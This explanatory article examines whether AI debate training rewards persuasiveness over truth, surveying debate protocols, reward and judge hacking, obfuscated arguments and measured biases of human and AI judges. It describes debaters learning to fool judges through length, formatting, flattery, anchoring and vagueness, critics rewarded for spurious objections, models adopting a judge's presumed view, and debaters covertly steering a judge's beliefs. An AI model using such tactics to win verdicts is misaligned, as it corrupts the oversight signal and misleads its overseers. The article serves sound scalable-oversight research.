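# Whether debate training rewards persuasiveness over truth

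## What does debate training reward?

In debate training, two artificial intelligence (AI) systems argue over a question in front of a judge, and the one the judge favours earns the reward. The judge can be a person or another AI model, usually a weaker one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions whose answers people cannot check on their own. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for training methods that keep giving accurate feedback once an AI system is more capable than its supervisor.

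Debate training rewards systems according to the judge's verdict, and judges make mistakes. It could produce systems that find true answers and explain them well, or systems that have learned which misleading arguments a particular judge will accept.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues, then at OpenAI, begin with existing ways of teaching machines. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting images, for a system to imitate. For others, such as a robot doing a backflip, a person can only recognise success. In that case people score the attempts, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. Both approaches fail when a person cannot tell whether an answer is right. Developers could train a second system to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, and so may the reply to it. Irving and colleagues propose letting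 that exchange continue until it reaches a point the judge can decide.

The game goes as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and training pushes each debater towards a higher probability of winning.

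Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand, but does not have to consider everything about every destination. The debaters pick out one line of argument, and the judge only has to assess where it ends. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's move was good, but can count the score once two champions have played the game out.

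One model can play both sides (self-play), so that each debater faces an opponent of its own strength. The judge gets a plain-language instruction, for example to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. That instruction affects training only through the judge's verdicts, so a debater can be rewarded for a useful falsehood if the judge mistakes it for the truth. Since human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Recent experiments often use a language model as the judge from the start.

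Once training ends, the debate is no longer necessary. The system can stop after step 2 and simply give its answer.

Debate as a decision aid is meant to inform the judge, while debate training uses a better-informed judge to change the model. In the experiment reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for and against factual claims over three rounds. Human judges recorded a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the debate. The experiment aimed to make people better informed and did not change GPT-4o. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), a report on debate training from the debate research group Arcadia Alignment, therefore treats the accuracy of the trained model's answers as the final measure, and not necessarily the accuracy of the judge.

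Decision-aid experiments are still relevant because they are much cheaper than training runs. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used them as a proxy for training in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and acknowledged the proxy's limits. In theory, debate gives accurate supervision only once training has brought the debaters to their best play. A model that hasn't been trained to debate may be articulate, but it hasn't been rewarded over thousands of training steps for whatever works on this judge. Good verdicts in such an experiment are therefore weak evidence of how the same judge will do with debaters who have been.

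### Assigned sides, chosen sides, proposer and critic

In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues counted it as an advantage that the rules don't assign any player to fool the judge. But the debaters may then have nothing to argue about. If they are fine-tuned to be truthful, they may drift towards the same position and differ only in wording. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a design that guards against this.

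Many experimenters therefore assign the sides, giving one debater the correct answer to a question and the other an incorrect one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with human debaters, mostly members of a university debating team. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained AI debaters under a similar rule. Assignment guarantees a disagreement, and because the experimenters already know the correct answer, they can count the judge's mistakes. It also tests whether honesty is the winning strategy. If the honest debater beats every liar, a debater trained to win should end up honest. But half the speeches come from a debater who can win only if the judge gets the question wrong, so training under this rule directly rewards successful deception.

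Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tried a compromise they call open debate. One debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and the other must argue for the opposite one. This is closer to real use, where a model's own answer may be right or wrong and its opponent needs to expose it when it is wrong.

In another variant, a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks or assesses it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses this variant on mathematics problems. The proposer writes a solution, the critic comments on it, and in a longer version the proposer replies. The judge then decides whether the proposer's final answer is correct. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers sample the judge's verdict eight times. The proposer's reward is *r*, the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's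 is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

When the proposer's answer is correct, a perfect judge would give the critic no reward, whatever it said. The critic can earn a reward on such a question only if the judge's verdict is wrong, so this form of the game rewards the critic for fooling the judge, at least some of the time. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge this in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and say that a critic who lies is still playing its part correctly. They accept this because only the proposer's opening answer goes into use, and they want it to survive the hardest attack available.

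*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an online research post, describes a version of debate in which the critic decides whether to agree or disagree with the proposer and argues for that position. Whether a trained critic would keep agreeing with correct answers depends on the reward for agreeing.

### What researchers compare debate with

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time and doubled its length limits, so that the judge read about as much argument per round as in a debate. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful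 whether or not it is.

Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede about their own results, because a coin toss decides which side the consultant argues, whereas a real model is usually right more than half the time on questions worth asking it. The researchers also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes, and a plain test in which the judge answers alone.

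For training, the most important comparison is with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge reads the question and the answer, nobody argues against the answer, and the judge's verdict is the reward. According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the closest untrained protocol is a consultancy cut down to its opening, where the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no further advocacy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that verdicts in both the short and the full consultancy depend entirely on the judge's own ability to classify answers. A debate adds a second source of information, which may be better or worse than the judge.

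Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why developers would use an AI judge to train models. No program can score the quality of a piece of writing or a research plan, and a single attempt at a long computer task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, which is far too much for people to review quickly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to supply rewards for the next generation.

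Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an answer checker. The model is rewarded only if its final answer matches the reference, so it can't earn reward by being persuasive. Researchers use RLVR as an upper comparison to see how much the same model could improve with a reliable reward. The standard is still imperfect because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets full reward. RLVR also requires ground-truth answers, which the tasks that motivate debate lack.

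| Method | Who argues | Who picks the answer | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, assigned sides | Two debaters | The experimenter | Judge's choice between two answers |
| Debate, chosen sides | Two debaters | Each debater | Judge's choice of winner |
| Proposer and critic | Proposer and critic | The proposer | Judge's verdict on the proposer's answer |
| Consultancy | One consultant | The experimenter, or the consultant in the open form | Judge's choice, where the method serves for training |
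| RLAIF | No one beyond the answer itself | The model in training | AI judge's verdict on the answer |
| RLVR | No one | The model in training | Match with a known correct answer |

### Where "convincing" and "correct" come apart

Every row of the table except the last has a judge's opinion in the final column. For a proposer, the average reward is just the share of its answers that the judge accepts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, splits this share into parts, and the split makes the worry about persuasion exact. Let *a* be the fraction of the proposer's answers that are correct, *s* the fraction of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *w* the fraction of incorrect answers that the judge accepts. Then

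acceptance rate = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

A proposer can raise its reward by answering more questions correctly, which increases *a* and is what the developers want. It can also present its correct answers more clearly, which increases *s* and does no harm, or make its incorrect answers more convincing, which increases *w*. The training algorithm receives only one number, so it treats a gain from *w* the same as a gain from *a*. If the judge never errs, *s* is 1 and *w* is 0, so convincing the judge is the same as being correct, and the acceptance rate equals the accuracy. When the judge does err, the acceptance rate differs from the accuracy by the amount of the error.

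Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits a weakness of the judge. A model can do either without planning to. If a confident closing sentence happens to persuade the judge to accept a few wrong answers, RL will make such sentences more common, just as it would a sound step in a proof. In a debate, a proposer can hack the judge by getting wrong answers accepted, and a critic can do it by getting right answers rejected with a spurious critique, an objection that persuades the judge despite being false or irrelevant.

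Whether training rewards persuasiveness or accuracy depends partly on which takes less effort to achieve. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. The team at Arcadia Alignment is similarly concerned that models will become compelling faster than they become accurate on questions that are hard to verify. Zhou found that in training without an opponent, a judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

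Irving and colleagues addressed the danger of rewarding persuasiveness over truth in their original proposal, in a section titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They argued that rewarding both debaters for honesty would make things worse, because no one has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies. They also noted that ordinary RL systems already learn to fool their reward functions, so debate did not introduce the problem. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to expose the lie, and the proposal rests on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

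### Counting the judge's errors

To find out whether a judge is being hacked, researchers run debates on questions with known answers and compare the verdicts with the ground truth. Each verdict on a proposer's answer is one of four types. A true positive (TP) accepts a correct answer, and a true negative (TN) rejects an incorrect one. A false positive (FP) wrongfully accepts an incorrect answer, and a false negative (FN) wrongfully rejects a correct one. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. The rate of wrongful acceptance, *w* in the formula above, is the number of FPs divided by the number of incorrect answers. The rate of wrongful rejection is the number of FNs divided by the number of correct answers.

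The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It equals 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when the verdicts are no better than chance, and −1 when every verdict is wrong.

Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, 50 of them correct. At first the judge accepts 40 of the correct answers and 5 of the incorrect ones. The proposer then trains on the judge's verdicts and becomes more persuasive without getting better at the task. The judge now accepts 48 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones. The last column of the table shows the opposite failure, starting from the same judge, in which a critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject nearly every answer.

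| | At first | Persuasive proposer | Persuasive critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| Correct answers rejected (FN) | 10 | 2 | 38 |
| Incorrect answers accepted (FP) | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| Incorrect answers rejected (TN) | 45 | 10 | 48 |
| Total acceptances | 45 | 88 | 14 |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 58% | 60% |
| Wrongful acceptance rate | 10% | 80% | 4% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 20% | 4% | 76% |
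| MCC | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The formula gives (40 × 45 − 5 × 10) / √(45 × 50 × 50 × 55) = 1,750 / 2,487 ≈ 0.70 for the first column and (48 × 10 − 40 × 2) / √(88 × 50 × 50 × 12) = 400 / 1,625 ≈ 0.25 for the second.

Over training, the reward climbs from 0.45 to 0.88 and acceptances nearly double, but the proposer solves no more problems than before. The verdicts also lose most of their information. An accepted answer was correct 89% of the time at first but only 55% afterwards, which is hardly better than picking one of the proposer's answers at random. A developer who watched only the reward might still conclude that training was going very well.

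The proposer's incentive to be right has shrunk too. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of acceptance from *w* to *s*, and Zhou calls the difference, *s* − *w*, the judge's discrimination. At first it is 0.80 − 0.10, so correcting a mistake raises expected reward by 0.70. With the persuaded judge, the gain is 0.96 − 0.80, or 0.16. Judge hacking can reinforce itself, because the more often the judge accepts wrong answers, the less the proposer gains by correcting them.

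The persuasive critic shows why no single error rate is enough. Wrongful acceptances fall from 10% to 4%, but the judge also rejects three-quarters of the correct answers. MCC drops in both cases, which is partly why Kenton, Janzer and colleagues chose it. They define reward hacking in their experiments as a decline in the judge's MCC during training. MCC is also more informative than accuracy when the numbers of correct and incorrect answers are very unequal. If 90 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts 88 of those and 9 of the 10 incorrect ones, its accuracy is 89% but its MCC is only 0.14.

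MCC can fall without any judge hacking, because it depends on the mix of answers as well as on the judge. If the error rates stay at 10% and 20%, as in the first column, but the proposer honestly improves until 90 of its 100 answers are correct, MCC falls from 0.70 to about 0.47. The remaining mistakes may also be subtler and harder for any judge to catch. A reader would want to see the two error rates and the proposer's accuracy before attributing a drop in MCC to judge hacking.

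## Why might winning a debate require telling the truth?

Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" in any particular setting. If it is, they hope debate has a stable outcome in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because neither could win more often by switching to a lie.

### The argument, premise by premise

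Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A false answer has a flaw somewhere, such as a false assumption, an omitted fact or a bad inference.
2. An opponent of equal ability can find the flaw.
3. Exposing one flaw is enough to win.
4. The judge can tell a sound refutation from an unsound one.
5. Debaters choose which answer to defend, so a debater who would lose with a falsehood can defend the truth instead.
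6. Therefore the best way to win is to be honest.

The rule that one flaw is enough differs from competitive debating between people, where a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. This rule lets a short debate settle a very large question. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If she gives the correct 15 for the numbers below 50, she must claim 11 for the rest, where there are 10. Bob challenges that half, and Alice splits it again. After about seven splits, she is defending the claim that a single number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13.

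Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate before a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In the theorem, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and an algorithm suited to the problem replaces the human judge. They present the result as an analogy, not a forecast for real systems.

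When a conclusion rests on several pieces of weak evidence, showing that one of them is weak does not refute the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also expect some judges to resist the rule that a single flaw loses the debate. A judge who has heard a debater make one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the first after the opponent refutes the second.

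Debaters lose the freedom to choose sides when experimenters assign them, or when a critic earns its reward only from rejections.

Whether honesty wins a debate depends mostly on the judge's ability to recognise a sound refutation. If Alice gives a false answer and Bob clearly states the flaw in it, Alice can still reply with a false defence. If her answer is true, Bob can still allege a flaw that does not exist. A judge who cannot check the matter herself sees much the same thing in both cases, an accusation and a denial, so honesty wins only if valid refutations persuade her more often than invalid ones.

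Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen debates between humans in which the judge chose the wrong answer, to see what went wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and so did not find or exploit the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made, and in 29%, the dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's. Some debates fell into more than one category. Stronger debaters might use the evidence better, but the other two kinds of failure are the judge's, and a stronger dishonest debater could make them more common.

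### A small model of the judge's errors

A simple model, made up here for illustration, shows how the argument depends on the judge. Let *q* be the probability that the judge rejects a false answer after hearing the criticism, and *f* the probability that she rejects a true one. The proposer is more likely to win with a true answer whenever *q* is greater than *f*. The difference in the chance of winning, *q* − *f*, is Zhou's measure of the judge's discrimination, expressed in rejections rather than acceptances.

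On an even mix of true and false answers, the judge's accuracy is the average of *q* and 1 − *f*. Compare a judge early in training with the same judge after the critic has learned to attack everything more persuasively:

| | Early critic | More persuasive critic |
|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected (*q*) | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| True answers rejected (*f*) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Advantage of truth (*q* − *f*) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
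| Judge accuracy, even mix | 85% | 67.5% |

The judge's accuracy falls, as it did with the persuasive critic in the earlier example, but proposers still win more often by telling the truth. In the second column, a proposer wins 40% of the time with a true answer and 5% with a false one, so training still pushes it towards the truth, though half as strongly. A debate can therefore keep rewarding honest proposers while its verdicts get worse, so a drop in judge accuracy doesn't show that lying has become the better strategy.

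The comparison assumes that the proposer knows the truth, which it may not on a hard question. Suppose an honest attempt is correct 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of true answers and rejects 90% of honest mistakes. The honest attempt then wins with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If the proposer can instead construct a falsehood that the judge rejects only 60% of the time, it wins with probability 0.40. The judge still accepts true answers twice as often as constructed falsehoods, but a proposer that doesn't know the truth wins more often by constructing a falsehood.

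Averages can also mislead because a proposer does not pick its falsehoods at random. Suppose it could give ten different false answers to a question. The judge rejects nine of them 98% of the time and the tenth only 15% of the time. Her average *q* is about 0.90, as in the first column, and with *f* at 0.20 the truth seems to have an advantage of 0.70. But the tenth falsehood wins 85% of the time and the truth wins 80%, so a proposer trained on this judge would learn to give the tenth answer. Honesty is the best strategy only if *q* exceeds *f* for the most convincing falsehood available, and a test on typical falsehoods may never include that one.

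The one experiment in the 2018 paper is a small demonstration using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a judge that received only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. They could not lie about a pixel but could choose which ones to show. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen in debate, it sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The test was demanding because the debaters had full access to the judge and searched thousands of possible continuations before each move. For each image, the researchers also tried all nine wrong digits and counted the liar's best result.

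On the remaining 11% or so of images, some lie beat the truth. These successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank space where an 8 would have had ink. Average accuracy was high, but the debaters' search still found the few lies that worked unusually well.

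### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Honest debaters might also have an advantage if arguing against one's own beliefs produces weaker arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. They asked four language models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) for their views on 300 questions, repeated and paraphrased each one, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers, which they treated as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of every question, with three turns of about 200 words per debater. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

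Carro and colleagues scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view than when they opposed it, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In a second test, Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its own view and one against. GPT-5-chat more often picked the argument against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (*p* < 0.0001 for each). So the debaters won more often when they argued for their own views, even though GPT-5-chat tended to rate those arguments lower. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate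 accounts, as it sometimes does in people, but they doubt how far this comparison applies to AI.

A simpler explanation is that the judge, Haiku, may have favored positions it already agreed with. When both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku's verdicts on a given question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of the debaters or their arguments. If Haiku tends to share the debaters' moral views, a model defending its own belief is usually also defending Haiku's, and would win more often without arguing any better. Carro and colleagues did not measure Haiku's beliefs separately, so they cannot rule this out. The experiment also compares two kinds of advocacy, not a lie with its refutation, and without correct answers it cannot show whether the more persuasive side was right.

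Its most telling result for debate training came from letting the models choose which side to argue. All four models abandoned their own view much more often when the researchers described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite view than when they gave no description. In the 2018 argument, debaters don't have to lie because they can choose their side, but these models, told to persuade, often used that choice to argue for the judge's likely view.

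### When everyone tells the truth and the judge reasons correctly

A dishonest answer can win a debate even if neither debater makes a false statement. Kovařík and Carey (2019) show this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a mathematical model they call feature debate. The model describes the world as a long list of facts, or features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is also between 0 and 1 and depends on some of these features. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature each per round for *N* rounds. Kovařík and Carey exclude false statements, reasoning that the opponent could point them out and the judge could check and punish them. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly on each fact, and rewards a debater whose answer is closer to her final belief than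 the opponent's.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without help. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as the scale allows. Kovařík and Carey construct three kinds of question on which this goes badly:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose a claim is true only if five conditions all hold, and they do, but the debate lasts four rounds. The honest debater can establish four conditions. The opponent fills its turns with irrelevant facts. If the judge considered each condition extremely unlikely beforehand, she still rejects the claim at the end.
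- **Unstable questions.** Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of features have the value 1, and 0 otherwise. Until the last relevant feature comes out, a judge with no prior leaning stays at one half, so both debaters do best by answering one half, which is certainly wrong. If she expects most features to be 0, each surprise swings her from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, and the last speaker benefits.
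- **Distracting evidence.** A debater reveals an unlikely problem, for instance that a building failed its fire inspection. The opponent then has to spend a turn on the equally unlikely fix, that the owner repaired the fault the next day. In a harsher version, one such statement takes several turns to explain away. A debater who is losing can raise one problem after another until the time runs out.

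The incentive to confuse or stall therefore comes from the time limit rather than the judge's gullibility. The judge in the model is still naive in one respect, because she treats each fact as if it were chosen at random. In the example of the five conditions, a shrewder judge might wonder why the opponent never named a condition that fails, since one would have been enough to settle the debate.

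Kovařík and Carey conclude from the model that if swapping the order of the speakers changes the payoffs a great deal, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. A small change does not show that the debate is reliable, since in the example of the five conditions the judge reaches the same wrong conclusion whoever speaks first.

More rounds usually help the true answer win, but how many are needed depends on how the evidence is distributed. When facts bear on a question independently, their weights add up, and each debater presents the strongest ones first. Suppose one fact of weight 3 favours the false answer, ten facts of weight 1 favour the true one, and each debater can present one fact per round. The false answer leads 3 to 2 after two rounds, but the true answer leads 4 to 3 after four. A short debate therefore favours the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong points,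 even if that side is wrong.

Even when the verdict is correct, debaters can choose which true statements to make. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a theoretical debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and loses if the judge finds one of them too far off. That debater can convey information about an unrelated matter by adjusting its reports slightly within the permitted tolerance. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and small enough adjustments do not affect who wins. This is a proof about an abstract protocol, and nobody has shown a trained model doing this. Still, it limits what a guarantee of honest verdicts would cover, since a debater could answer the question truthfully while steering the judge's beliefs about something else.

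### Flaws that nobody can find

The prime-counting example works because Bob always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. Now suppose Alice claims that an enormous number has no factors. Fast tests can show that this is false without revealing the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but if the number is large enough, neither can work out which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses factoring in this way to illustrate an obfuscated argument, in which a debater breaks a false claim into steps so that neither debater can feasibly find the false step.

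The truth can lose even when the judge is unbiased and checks every step perfectly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that if exactly one of the 100 ranges contains a factor and Bob has to name it, he can only guess. In the small model, *q* is then 0.01 and *f* is 0, since a perfect checker never finds a flaw in a sound argument. Accuracy on an even mix of sound and flawed arguments is 50.5%, barely better than chance. If the judge instead accepted Bob's complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, she would reject every false argument of this kind, but also every true one, because a dishonest critic can make the same complaint about a long and sound proof.

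Obfuscation therefore needs a different solution from judge hacking. A more careful judge or a panel of judges would not help, because no debater has located an error for them to judge. More rounds would help only if there were enough to go through the whole argument. The problem did not arise in the 2018 theorem because its debaters had unlimited computing power and could find the factor. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls obfuscated arguments the main way a trained debate could fail to reach the result that a complete examination of the arguments would.

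Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a partial fix, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be false instead of having to locate the error. In the example, Bob would give each range a 1% chance of containing a factor. If Alice knows no more than Bob about where the factor lies, she cannot show that his estimates are wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems with a simpler rule. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob either disputes one part or shows that her case is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most published papers on it are sound and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob checks a random paper from those she cited, he has at least a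 (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching a lie. If she says instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false citation could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rule, he can object that her case is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

If a disputed part must itself be broken down, the chances of catching a lie at each level are multiplied together. With three levels like the first example, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, and about 300 repetitions would raise his chance to 99%. Checking all 99 parts at each of three levels would mean examining 970,299 items. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question and not just on average.

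The guarantee covers only claims that have a robust argument. A true conclusion that depends on 50 indispensable steps cannot win under this rule. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgment only to obtain verdicts. Their proof assumes that once the debate has narrowed to a single small claim, the human judge's verdict on it is correct.

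## How can a judge who is usually right still be exploited?

Real judges, unlike the one in Li and colleagues' proof, make mistakes even on small claims, and some of those mistakes are systematic. Random errors average out if developers collect several verdicts. But a systematic error recurs whenever the same kind of question or argument comes up, so a debater that happens to find one can keep earning reward from it.

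### What sways human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) built debates from four detective stories. Such stories are convenient for testing rhetoric because both sides work from the same facts and the author has settled who did it. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. The researchers told both not to invent evidence, then regenerated one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of four tactics: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which fixes the judge's attention on an early piece of information so that later evidence counts for less. The analysis covers 369 people, who each judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

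The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of the four was statistically significant alone, so although the experiment is good evidence that such rhetoric works, it can't reliably rank the tactics.

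Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of an average rhetorical flourish. They may still be a fair guide to what happens in training, because training also discards whatever fails to move the judge. A bigger uncertainty is that only one side used a tactic in each debate. If both debaters learned the same tactic, its effects might cancel out, unless it helps a false case more than a true one.

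Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a tactic, and 11% identified the tactic. Judges who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they picked the first speaker about 60% of the time whether or not it was right. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, so the difference may have arisen because the culprits were easier to identify in one pair of stories than in the other. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), an evaluation of systems that hold spoken conversations, found that its human judges had almost no preference for position (−1.76%) but clearly preferred longer responses (+12.9%).

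People may also defer to a model they believe is capable. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was usually but not always right, showed them its answers and let them research the questions online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. Both results depend on what the judge believes beforehand. Those beliefs can also work against an honest debater whose answer sounds implausible.

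### What sways AI judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges hundreds of pairs of answers that differed in only one respect. One set of 50 pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Another 50 paired an answer with a padded version about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. Each score below is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the formatted or longer version, minus the share on which it preferred the other.

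| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown might be easier to read, so two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs for comparison. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The models differed more in their preference for length. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, so a debater that learned to pad its speeches for one judge might lose by doing so before another. All five models did recognise useful length, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter one had been cut off.

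Other kinds of AI judge also favour length. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested preferred the longer of two spoken answers that had received equal ratings. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text were more vulnerable to wordiness than to the order of the answers. *MTalk-Bench* measured a length bias of 17.3% in AI judges, somewhat higher than in humans.

The evidence on whether judges favour an answer because of its position is mixed. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04 in all five models, but used two identical answers. That makes a tie the obvious verdict and may hide a bias that appears when the answers differ. *MTalk-Bench* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first response by 4.74%, and the judges in *MM-JudgeBias* varied widely.

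A judge can also favor flattery and vagueness too much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of AI models and people on answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time, using 100 pairs per feature and three human verdicts on each pair. The models preferred answers laid out as lists 89.5% of the time and wordier answers 60.1% of the time. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The models also chose vague answers, which make many broad claims and few specific ones, much more often than people did. In a debate, vagueness also helps a debater by giving the opponent little to refute.

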